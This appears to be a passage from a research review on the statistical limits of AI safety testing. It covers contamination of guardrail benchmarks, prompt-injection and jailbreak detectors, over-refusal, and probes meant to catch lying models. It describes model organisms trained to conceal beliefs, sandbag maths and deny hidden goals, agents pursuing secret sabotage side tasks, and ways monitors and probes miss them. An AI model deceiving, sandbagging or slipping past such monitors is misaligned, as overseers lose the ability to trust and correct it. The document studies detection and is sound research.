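Kaur compares two hypotheses. An unsafe system produces harm on a share p_u of prompts, and an acceptable system on a smaller share p_s, which is half of p_u in her main examples. With n independent prompts, the unsafe system has a (1 − p_u)^n chance of producing no harm, and the acceptable one a (1 − p_s)^n chance. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

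Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

By Bayes' rule, a clean test multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a system produces no harm on any of them. If an unsafe system produces harm on 1% of such prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, this result is 0.073 times as likely from the unsafe system as from the acceptable one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should still put that chance at about 44%.

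To find how many prompts are enough, Kaur sets a target τ that Λ must not exceed. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]. When harm is rare, this is approximately −ln τ / (p_u − p_s), so a harm rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many prompts:

| What the clean test must achieve | Prompts needed if p_u is 1% | Prompts needed if p_u is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 |
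| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 |

The row for a 5% chance of passing uses the zero-failure formula, which doesn't take the acceptable system into account. For the other rows, Kaur derives the target from how bad a wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require evidence that cuts those odds a hundredfold.

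A limited budget therefore limits what a clean result can show. Kaur defines a budget's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within that budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean test can't halve the odds if p_u is below about 1.4 in 100,000. By the same formula, it can't cut them a hundredfold if p_u is below about 9 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare. But she argues that if one is, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

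Newer sampling methods can partly overcome this limit. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more computation to partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. Both methods reduce the computation needed to measure rare harm on the prompts tested, but neither makes those prompts representative of real use.

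### Separating safe systems from unsafe ones

Kaur's formula also covers expert testers who adapt their attacks as they go, because it needs only the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe system and the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Had the campaign succeeded against 90% of both, a failure would be no evidence either way. How informative a procedure is depends on how well it distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones, which a high attack success rate can't establish by itself.

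To measure how well a campaign detects unsafe systems, testers need to try it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating how often the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model is even harder. She also warns that a campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

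In the billing scenario, too, if the agent disables the logging with an obvious command, both good and bad monitors will catch it, so a pass is weak evidence that the monitor is good.

### How tuning breaks the calculation

Kaur's sample sizes depend on independent trials, a fixed scoring rule and test prompts that resemble those a system will meet in use. She assumed the harm rates, because developers have published few measured ones. Even without tuning, benchmark prompts are often not independent, because many come from the same templates. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be worth only about 153 independent prompts. That is too few to meet the 5% standard at a 1% harm rate, though 520 independent prompts would meet it easily.

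It is also doubtful that AdvBench resembles real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, and real attacks may look more like the benchmarks.

Tuning removes independence more directly, because each rewrite is based on earlier results from the same recordings. Running 30 versions on 20 recordings produces 600 verdicts, but far fewer than 600 independent trials.

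The likelihood ratio shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a good monitor catches 95% of recordings like these and a poor one catches 70%. With a single version, the good monitor has a 92% chance of catching at least 18 out of 20, and the poor one has a 3.5% chance. The result multiplies the odds that the monitor is good by about 26. If the developer instead tries 30 independent versions, all equally good or all equally poor, and reports the best, the good monitor is almost certain to reach 18 and the poor one has the 66% chance calculated earlier. The same score then multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the developer keeps rewriting the monitor until it passes, both chances approach 100% and the factor approaches 1. Catching 18 of 20 new recordings in a single run of the finished monitor would bring the factor back to 26, but only as evidence about billing repairs.

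## Refusal filters on familiar and unfamiliar requests

The billing developer can at least record new agent sessions, but developers of guardrail models mostly test on published lists of requests. Anyone can train on these lists or test successive versions of a model on them, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

Developers build a guardrail model by training an existing language model or a smaller text classifier on thousands of requests labelled safe or unsafe. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small open language model on Russian and English examples. Their filter compares the model's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and returns the word with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Where they could, they paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same subject to measure whether the filter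 was blocking a whole topic.

### How test requests leak into development

Training a filter on test data is the most direct way to tune it to its own test. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a Polish filter on 26,248 texts, mostly from public collections. When they audited the benchmarks they hoped to use, they found 899 of PL-Guard's 900 rows in the training data, because they had added its test files as an ordinary source. They dropped the benchmark and reported the mistake.

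Developers can also train on test prompts without knowing it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that WildChat, a popular open dataset, overlaps with safety evaluations. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a public test of refusals, warns that its own prompts may leak into training data and suggests keeping a private set of prompts.

Audits usually look for long runs of words shared by the training data and the test. *InvThink* (2025), a paper on a training method for safer models, found no 13-word run shared by its training data and a test of 313 harmful requests. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared ten-word runs between a guardrail's training data and two agent benchmarks. These checks find copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Oblakov and colleagues tested their filter on 4,417 prompt injections (text that tries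 to override an AI's instructions) in English and in Russian translation. At least 27.1% of the Russian set overlapped with their training data. The English set showed little overlap, but the researchers don't treat it as an independent test because their scan didn't compare texts across languages.

Repeatedly comparing versions on one benchmark can inflate a score even if no test prompt enters the training data. Górski and colleagues did not train on any of the 520 prompts in Gadzi Język, another Polish benchmark, but they used scores on it to choose their underlying model and their final version, much as the billing developer chose among 30 prompts. Their filter beat an existing one, Sójka, on that benchmark by a small but statistically significant margin on one of two measures. On four other public benchmarks that neither team had used for selection, each filter did better on two.

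### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful aim inside a plausible story, such as a security audit or a student's thesis. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the top scorer overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. The smallest fall was 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suggests that the models may have been overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them, but acknowledges that the gap can't prove the benchmarks were in their training data.

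Part of the gap comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has about 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, and the new set has 135 and ten. A filter that let everything through would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second, a gap of about 32 points that isn't caused by familiarity or difficulty. Young's published totals can be used to estimate the share of harmful prompts each filter caught. The table gives ranges because the totals don't include how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter allowed.

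| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
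| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, yet it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from about 90% to roughly a third, a drop far too large to be chance even with 135 prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy hardly fell, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and blocked about a third of the harmless ones. Young's advice to prefer filters with small gaps between the two sets would therefore favour a poor filter here.

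The choice of new prompts and their labels may partly explain why Qwen3Guard fell. The prompts came from the study itself, for which Young chose styles of attack expected to succeed, and 75 of the 145 used a research or business framing. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one prompt, the writer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died, and in another, the writer asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Both belong to categories in which Young counted almost every pass as an error, but a filter for dangerous content could reasonably allow them.

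Unfamiliar wording alone doesn't seem to defeat Qwen3Guard. Oblakov and colleagues ran it on their own unpublished Russian test, which Alibaba presumably couldn't have trained on. It caught about 92% of the plainly written harmful requests, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. It still caught about 85% when they disguised the requests by methods such as swapping characters. Much of its drop in Young's study therefore probably comes from the framing and the labels, although contamination could also have raised its public score.

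### Holding difficulty constant

To measure the effect of familiarity, a tester needs new requests that are as hard as the public ones. Several writers could produce them by following the public benchmark's original instructions and matching its mix of topics, styles and labels. If readers who don't know which requests are new can't tell the two sets apart, but a filter scores much better on the public set, the filter has probably benefited from that set being public.

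*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) used this kind of design for language models. It describes how to build a "retro-holdout", a new set of questions written after a benchmark has become public. The new set must pass four tests of whether it and the benchmark could have come from the same distribution. The study evaluated twenty models on a retro-holdout called Retro-Misconceptions and found measurable inflation in public scores. Passing the four tests doesn't prove that two sets are equally hard, especially if they are small, but sets that pass are much better matched than Young's blunt public requests and disguised new ones. The study tested question answering, so it doesn't establish how much contamination inflates the scores of guardrail models.

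Someone with access to the training data can instead keep the test fixed and change the training. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for the individual steps of an agent's work, removed training examples that used tools closely resembling those in its benchmarks. The retrained guardrail's scores did not drop systematically, so the original scores probably didn't come mainly from familiarity with those tools.

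### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall. The detector protectai-v2 had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 synthetic prompts that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts that the researchers describe as unseen. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

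F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

An F1 of 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and 0 means the detector caught nothing. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have a catch rate of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. Neves and colleagues say they report each detector's best F1 across thresholds. With a full range of thresholds, no detector could score below 0.667, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold or a range that didn't go low enough. The detector's AUROC on the same prompts was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

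The labels are a bigger problem, because developers built protectai-v2 to detect prompt injection, whereas JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a president. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested what appears to be the same detector on other datasets, where it flagged none of the plain harmful requests but 73.6% of the jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play or similar tricks to get around a model's restrictions. The zero therefore mainly shows that the detector was built to detect something else. It is also doubtful that JailbreakBench was unseen, since it is a published benchmark that Young put in the public set.

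The results for GuardNet, the filter that Neves and colleagues built themselves, are better evidence that a tuned score can fail to carry over to other prompts. On the 50 prompts, its F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the best threshold for those prompts. On JailbreakBench, its F1 was only 0.714 even at the best threshold for that benchmark, not far above the 0.667 that a filter would score by flagging everything. GuardNet's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.747. This drop is substantial, but it still reflects differences in difficulty and in what counts as harmful, as well as unfamiliarity.

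### Filters that partly carry over

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained the same small filter separately on each of three datasets and tested each trained filter on all three. The table shows the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the largest version of the filter.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
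|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

All versions in a column are tested on the same dataset, so the test's difficulty can't explain the differences between them. The version trained on the matching dataset always does best, by 6 to 20 points. Some of that advantage probably comes from learning how each dataset separates safe from unsafe. The other versions have still learned a good deal that applies to a dataset they never trained on.

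Fomin tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new prompts from datasets it had trained on. When he left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well by recognising the source, for example from the formatting of office emails. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. But removing the shortcuts he had identified barely changed the result, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap between the two scores.

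An AUROC of 0.912 is still useful, but it is an average of results that vary widely. Leaving out a dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one case and 25.4 in another. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of injections hidden in tool outputs, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Changing the format of a filter's input can lower its score more than changing the dataset. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of Qwen3Guard that scores about 85 on one standard set of prompts, but its F1 on records of agents' work was below 10. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations and records of one or several agents, then retrained the filter on these versions. Its score on the agent records rose to 66, and its average on the standard tests fell by less than half a point. F1 alone doesn't show how much of the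 gain came from flagging more records, whether harmful or not, because a filter that flagged every record would score 67 if half of them were harmful.

All these tests use fixed prompts, and defences that seemed strong on fixed prompts have often failed against testers who adapt to them.

### Refusing harmless requests

A developer who tunes a filter on a demonstration set of harmful requests can improve its score by making it flag more of everything. Fomin tested four prompts that told a Llama model to act as a filter. The plainest caught 11% of injections hidden in outside data, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, caught 93% but also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. It would be the obvious choice in a test containing only attacks, because such a test would not show the false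 alarms. A dedicated detector from the company Deepset caught almost every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, too many for practical use.

Górski and colleagues had the same problem with Gadzi Język, where 97% of the prompts are labelled "crime". A filter that flags crime on every input, and nothing else, scores 0.910 on one common version of F1. When they fitted their own filter's thresholds to this benchmark, it flagged crime on every safe text. Refitting the thresholds with safe examples included made the filter usable, but it then caught fewer adversarial prompts. They published both sets of results.

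Large test suites can also lack harmless examples, as do seven of the 19 groups of benchmarks that Oblakov and colleagues used. Their filter missed only four of the 4,417 Russian prompt injections, but that result doesn't include a false alarm rate. On a separate test that included harmless requests, the filter flagged 1.6% of those written normally and 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common mistake among people who switch between Russian and English.

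Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries a similar risk. *InvThink* notes that rewarding safety alone can teach a model to refuse harmless questions. It reports a false refusal rate of 32% on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, even with a penalty for such refusals.

The false alarm rate also depends on which harmless requests the developer tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes borderline prompts that Meta wrote to measure false refusals, including one about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses harmless prompts with attack-like wording for the same purpose. Young's harmless prompts were mostly ordinary conversation, and Qwen3Guard blocked about 9% of them. It might well block a larger share of questions about poisons from people with good reason to ask, such as toxicology students. Young's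 examples include such a question, but in a category where letting a prompt through nearly always counted as a mistake.

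## Lie detectors on new kinds of lie

A guardrail model can often judge a request from its wording, but a lie detector may not be able to judge an answer that way, because "I don't know" is a lie if the AI knows and honest if it doesn't. Many researchers therefore build lie detectors from probes like those Fomin tested, which read a model's internal activations. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that such a probe caught several kinds of deception absent from its training data. In later tests, probes often did well on one kind of lie and badly on another.

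### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, that it updates layer by layer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and its list for each token has 8,192 numbers.

To find a pattern in a model's activations that goes with lying, researchers need matched examples of honesty and dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in 2025. Researchers take about 200 simple statements and feed each to the model twice, as if the model had written it. The two copies differ only in the instruction they follow. One follows "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other has "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe reads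 "The blue whale is the" but not whether "largest" or "smallest" comes next.

Averaging one layer's activations over the remaining tokens gives a single vector z for each copy. The probe's score is

s = w · z + b

where w is a vector of the same length, called the probe's direction, and b is a constant. Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the deceptive copies score high and the honest ones low. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive z minus the average honest z. Finally, the developer sets a threshold, often at the score that only 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed.

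According to Natarajan and colleagues, the 2025 probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included an AI concealing insider trading and another deliberately underperforming. Its reported catch rate was at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. However, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method scores an answer by averaging its tokens' scores, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on a role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

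The recipe also did worse when Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On one set of questions, where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to lie about them, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing.

### Many directions fit the same data

A standard training set of instruction pairs has 550 examples, far fewer than the 8,192 numbers in each of Llama's activation vectors. If a direction separates the honest examples from the dishonest ones, adding a vector at right angles to all 550 activation vectors doesn't change any training score. There are at least 8,192 − 550 = 7,642 independent vectors of this kind, so the training data leave the direction largely undetermined, and the possible directions can give very different scores on new data.

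If every lie in a training set comes from a model playing a part and every honest answer comes from a model speaking as itself, a probe that reads only a "lying" component of the activations will separate the examples perfectly. So will a probe that reads only a "role-play" component, and one that adds the two. Their training scores therefore don't show how they will differ on a truthful answer given in role and a lie told in the model's own voice. The lying probe ranks this pair correctly, the role-play probe ranks it the wrong way round, and the combined probe can't separate the two.

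Something similar seems to happen in practice. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes while varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the statements only 2.5%, so the phrasing of the instruction to deceive largely determines what the probe detects. Their version of the 2025 probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation.

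von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed three tests in which truth comes apart from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A model normally finds true answers more probable than false ones. Here, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a false answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- **The character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but it has no instruction to say so.
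- **Compliance.** The model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then built a probe that passed them all, but they designed it in response to those failures and trained it partly on answers that conflict with instructions. Its success on the compliance test is therefore a tuned result.

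### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models produced, divided into seven datasets. It showed clearly that probes work better on some datasets than on others. The table shows how a probe trained on instruction pairs performed on Llama 3.3 70B's answers in six of the seven datasets.

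| What the model does when it lies | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lies in a game that encourages it to deceive | 1.00 |
| Makes false factual claims that the prompt encourages | 0.95 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.45 |
| Chooses a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

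An AUROC of 0.12 means the probe gave the honest answer the higher score in 88% of pairs. Flipping the probe's sign would raise the AUROC on that dataset to 0.88, but the probe would then misrank most pairs in the three datasets where it did best.

Some of the low scores may come from bad labels. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check the supposedly correct answers in the multiple-choice dataset, where the probe scored 0.41. The checker disagreed with those answers in 34% of the cases labelled as Llama's lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Llama may therefore have been telling the truth in some of the cases labelled as lies.

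The probe above reads layer 20. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe the same way at layer 40. Its AUROC rose to 0.936 on denials of hazardous knowledge but was only 0.338 on insider trading. A developer whose showcase scenario was insider trading would choose layer 20, and one who cared about hidden knowledge would choose layer 40. Each could publish a score above 0.9 with a detector that tended to rate the other developer's lies as less deceptive than honest answers.

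Even with an AUROC of 0.936, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies in that dataset at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The probe scored most of the lies higher than honest answers to similar questions, but all the lies fell below the threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't reflect this failure.

### Models that may believe what they say

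The model that keeps the user's gender secret is a model organism, meaning that researchers deliberately trained it to have a known fault so that they could test detection methods on it. A model organism is suitable for testing a lie detector only if it actually lies, which on the usual definition means saying something false while believing it to be false. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may produce the words by reflex, without any sense that they are false, and in either case it isn't lying.

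Suppose a test labels 100 trained denials as lies, but in 50 of them the model believes what it says. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 50 and none of the honest answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of labelled lies it flags and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged, would be (50% + 100%) / 2, or 0.75. A detector that recognised only the style of a trained denial could flag all 100 and nothing else, and score 1.0. Testing on a model that doesn't believe its denials are false can make a good detector appear to fail and a bad one appear to succeed, which puts earlier results of both kinds in doubt.

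Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Several developers had checked only behaviour. In one family, whose models deliberately underperform, the developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". An earlier organism that was supposed to think the user was female assumed a male user in 23% of tests. Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for organisms, is also unreliable when asked about itself. Without special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours it didn't have in 17.5% to 20% of answers, compared with 2.5% or less for two newer Qwen models.

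So the AISI team built 13 organisms from those two Qwen models, which reason in writing before they answer. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that it should use feminine forms and does so. But if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does and should deny it, then denies it. For the detector tests, the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief. On unfamiliar tasks, the gender organisms acted on their beliefs in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The organisms trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

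They then compared detectors on these organisms and on lies that the same base models told when prompted to. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe built on the 2025 recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
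| Classifier using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The 2025 probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but at its threshold it did little better than guessing.

A judge model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The researchers warn that the test favours this judge, because they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. An AI that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would have been excluded. They see this circularity as hard to avoid, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, and so a test set can include only lies that some method can already expose.

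To check whether training explains the table's lower scores on trained lies than on prompted ones, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender organism's instructions in a prompt. The 2025 probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at about chance, so they failed on this kind of secret even without training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained organism probably comes from the training.

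Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one auditing tool among several. Their model organisms come from two closely related models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors.

### A detector built on one benchmark and tested on another

Al Zami and colleagues developed a detector on Liars' Bench and then entered it in an outside test under rules they had fixed beforehand. To measure how well probes transfer between datasets, they first trained a separate probe for Llama on each of six datasets (five from Liars' Bench, plus the instruction pairs). A probe averaged 0.983 on its own dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 pairings of a training set with a different test set scored below 0.5.

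The team used a method that needs no examples from the benchmark, to avoid fitting a detector to the quirks of one dataset. The model plays deceptive and honest characters, and the method subtracts the average activations for the honest ones from those for the deceptive ones. The published version, with eight deceptive and seven honest characters, worked badly on denials of hazardous knowledge. The team therefore added four characters who deny things they know and six honest counterparts. The detector's average AUROC on Llama over the five Liars' Bench datasets rose from 0.798 to 0.899.

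They then examined where this improvement came from. Of the 139 lies in the dataset that had prompted the change, 125 were denials of knowledge. A direction built only from the new characters flagged 88% of the lies, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was responding to the words of a denial. When the researchers compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." (78 lies and 112 honest replies), none of the three main character-based directions did better than the best random directions. They also added random characters to random sets of characters, and about one in six of these sets improved as much as their own had. The change had therefore raised the score on the failed case without showing that the detector could recognise that kind of lie.

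They therefore added a second component. It compares the model's activations during the same scripted denial when it follows questions the model can answer and when it follows questions nobody can answer. On the 190 identical replies, this component scored 0.793, above the range for random directions. They chose the sum of the two components as their detector, which averaged 0.906 on the five development datasets.

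The outside test was Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition that ranked lie detectors on ten datasets from model organisms and models prompted to lie. Al Zami and colleagues preregistered their protocol in the sense that they froze it before reading any test data. They could read only eight of the ten datasets, because the files needed to run the model organisms for the other two were not openly available.

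| Detector | Five development datasets (Llama) | Eight outside datasets | Rank among 30 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen detector | 0.906 | 0.657 | 16th |
| Character-based direction alone | 0.899 | 0.705 | 11th |
| Ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.778 | 0.784 | 5th |

The chosen detector's score fell by 0.249, which put it below the ordinary probe. The team had not adapted that probe to the benchmark's failures, and it scored about the same as before.

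Tuning doesn't account for all of that fall, because the outside test also used a different model. The chosen detector scored 0.960 on new lies from Llama, under prompts the team had not used before. It scored 0.625 on new lies from Gemma 3 27B and only 0.533 on the Liars' Bench datasets for an older Qwen model, so much of the 0.906 was evidently specific to Llama. But the ordinary probe's score didn't fall with the same change of model in the competition, so a harder test can't explain the whole difference.

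The team recorded two departures from the frozen protocol:

- For an organism called Echoblast, a planned check on the development data failed, because answers labelled as the organism's looked like the base model's. The team accepted the organism anyway, on the strength of the text of its test replies.
- Some recordings of the game Blood on the Clocktower were too long for the server. The rule was to shorten a recording only after it had failed, but the team shortened all the overlong ones as soon as one failed.

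The first could matter, because the chosen detector scored just 0.189 on Echoblast. Leaving that dataset out would raise the detector's average to 0.724, still below the ordinary probe's 0.786 on the same seven datasets. It is also unclear whether the competition's own activation data for the Qwen organisms included the training that made them lie, which makes comparisons with other entries less certain.

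Keeping or removing the models' written reasoning had a large effect on the ranking. The main analysis removed it, as the competition's starter kit did. With the reasoning kept, the chosen detector would have scored 0.758 and come 7th, and the character-based direction would have scored 0.799 and come 3rd. The team reported 16th place as the main result because the protocol had already named the main analysis. Without such a protocol, a developer could have found a good reason to keep the reasoning.

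### What broader training data buys

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, are more optimistic about probes. In October 2026 they released FIBS, a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. The families include deception games, misreported tool results and ordinary conversations followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The truth is either stated in the transcript or common knowledge, so they could label falsehoods without guessing what a particular model believed. They trained four probe designs on these data, from a linear probe to a small neural network that reads many tokens and layers together.

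Researchers tested the probes on AI agents secretly pursuing a second task alongside the one a user had given them. After each action, the researchers appended a question about the agent's conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of simulated agent tasks. The strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. Among the steps after sabotage began, the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor using the model Kimi K3 did, at a 1% false alarm rate.

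These are strong results on tasks very different from the training data, but the test conditions helped in two ways. The researchers set the 1% threshold on harmless steps from the test itself, so it didn't have to carry over from other data. On BashArena, they also used a question that mentioned "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long sessions. A company watching for unknown misconduct would not know which question to ask.

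Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried their approach on seven of AISI's organisms and one of their own. The AUROC for separating false denials of a hidden goal from true ones was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms. These results look far better than AISI's, but training on FIBS may not be the reason. The researchers also asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This method needs no probe, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Like AISI's test, theirs kept only lies that a monitor could spot in the written reasoning.

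The remaining organism, which underperforms at maths, scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone just asks about it. When they put an example of the behaviour into the conversation first, the score rose to 0.93. The explanation is plausible, but they looked for it after the probe had failed. It also depends on what the organism believes, and uncertainty about that makes other organisms hard to interpret too.

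To test whether variety or volume mattered more, the researchers kept the number of training transcripts fixed and changed the number of families they came from. With 6,000 transcripts, using more families often helped, mainly compared with using just one. It changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 transcripts and at most 0.005 with 39,000. But adding transcripts kept improving most probes up to the full training set. This comparison covers only SHADE-Arena, where the best scores leave little room for improvement, and at 39,000 transcripts it compares only 14 families with 28.

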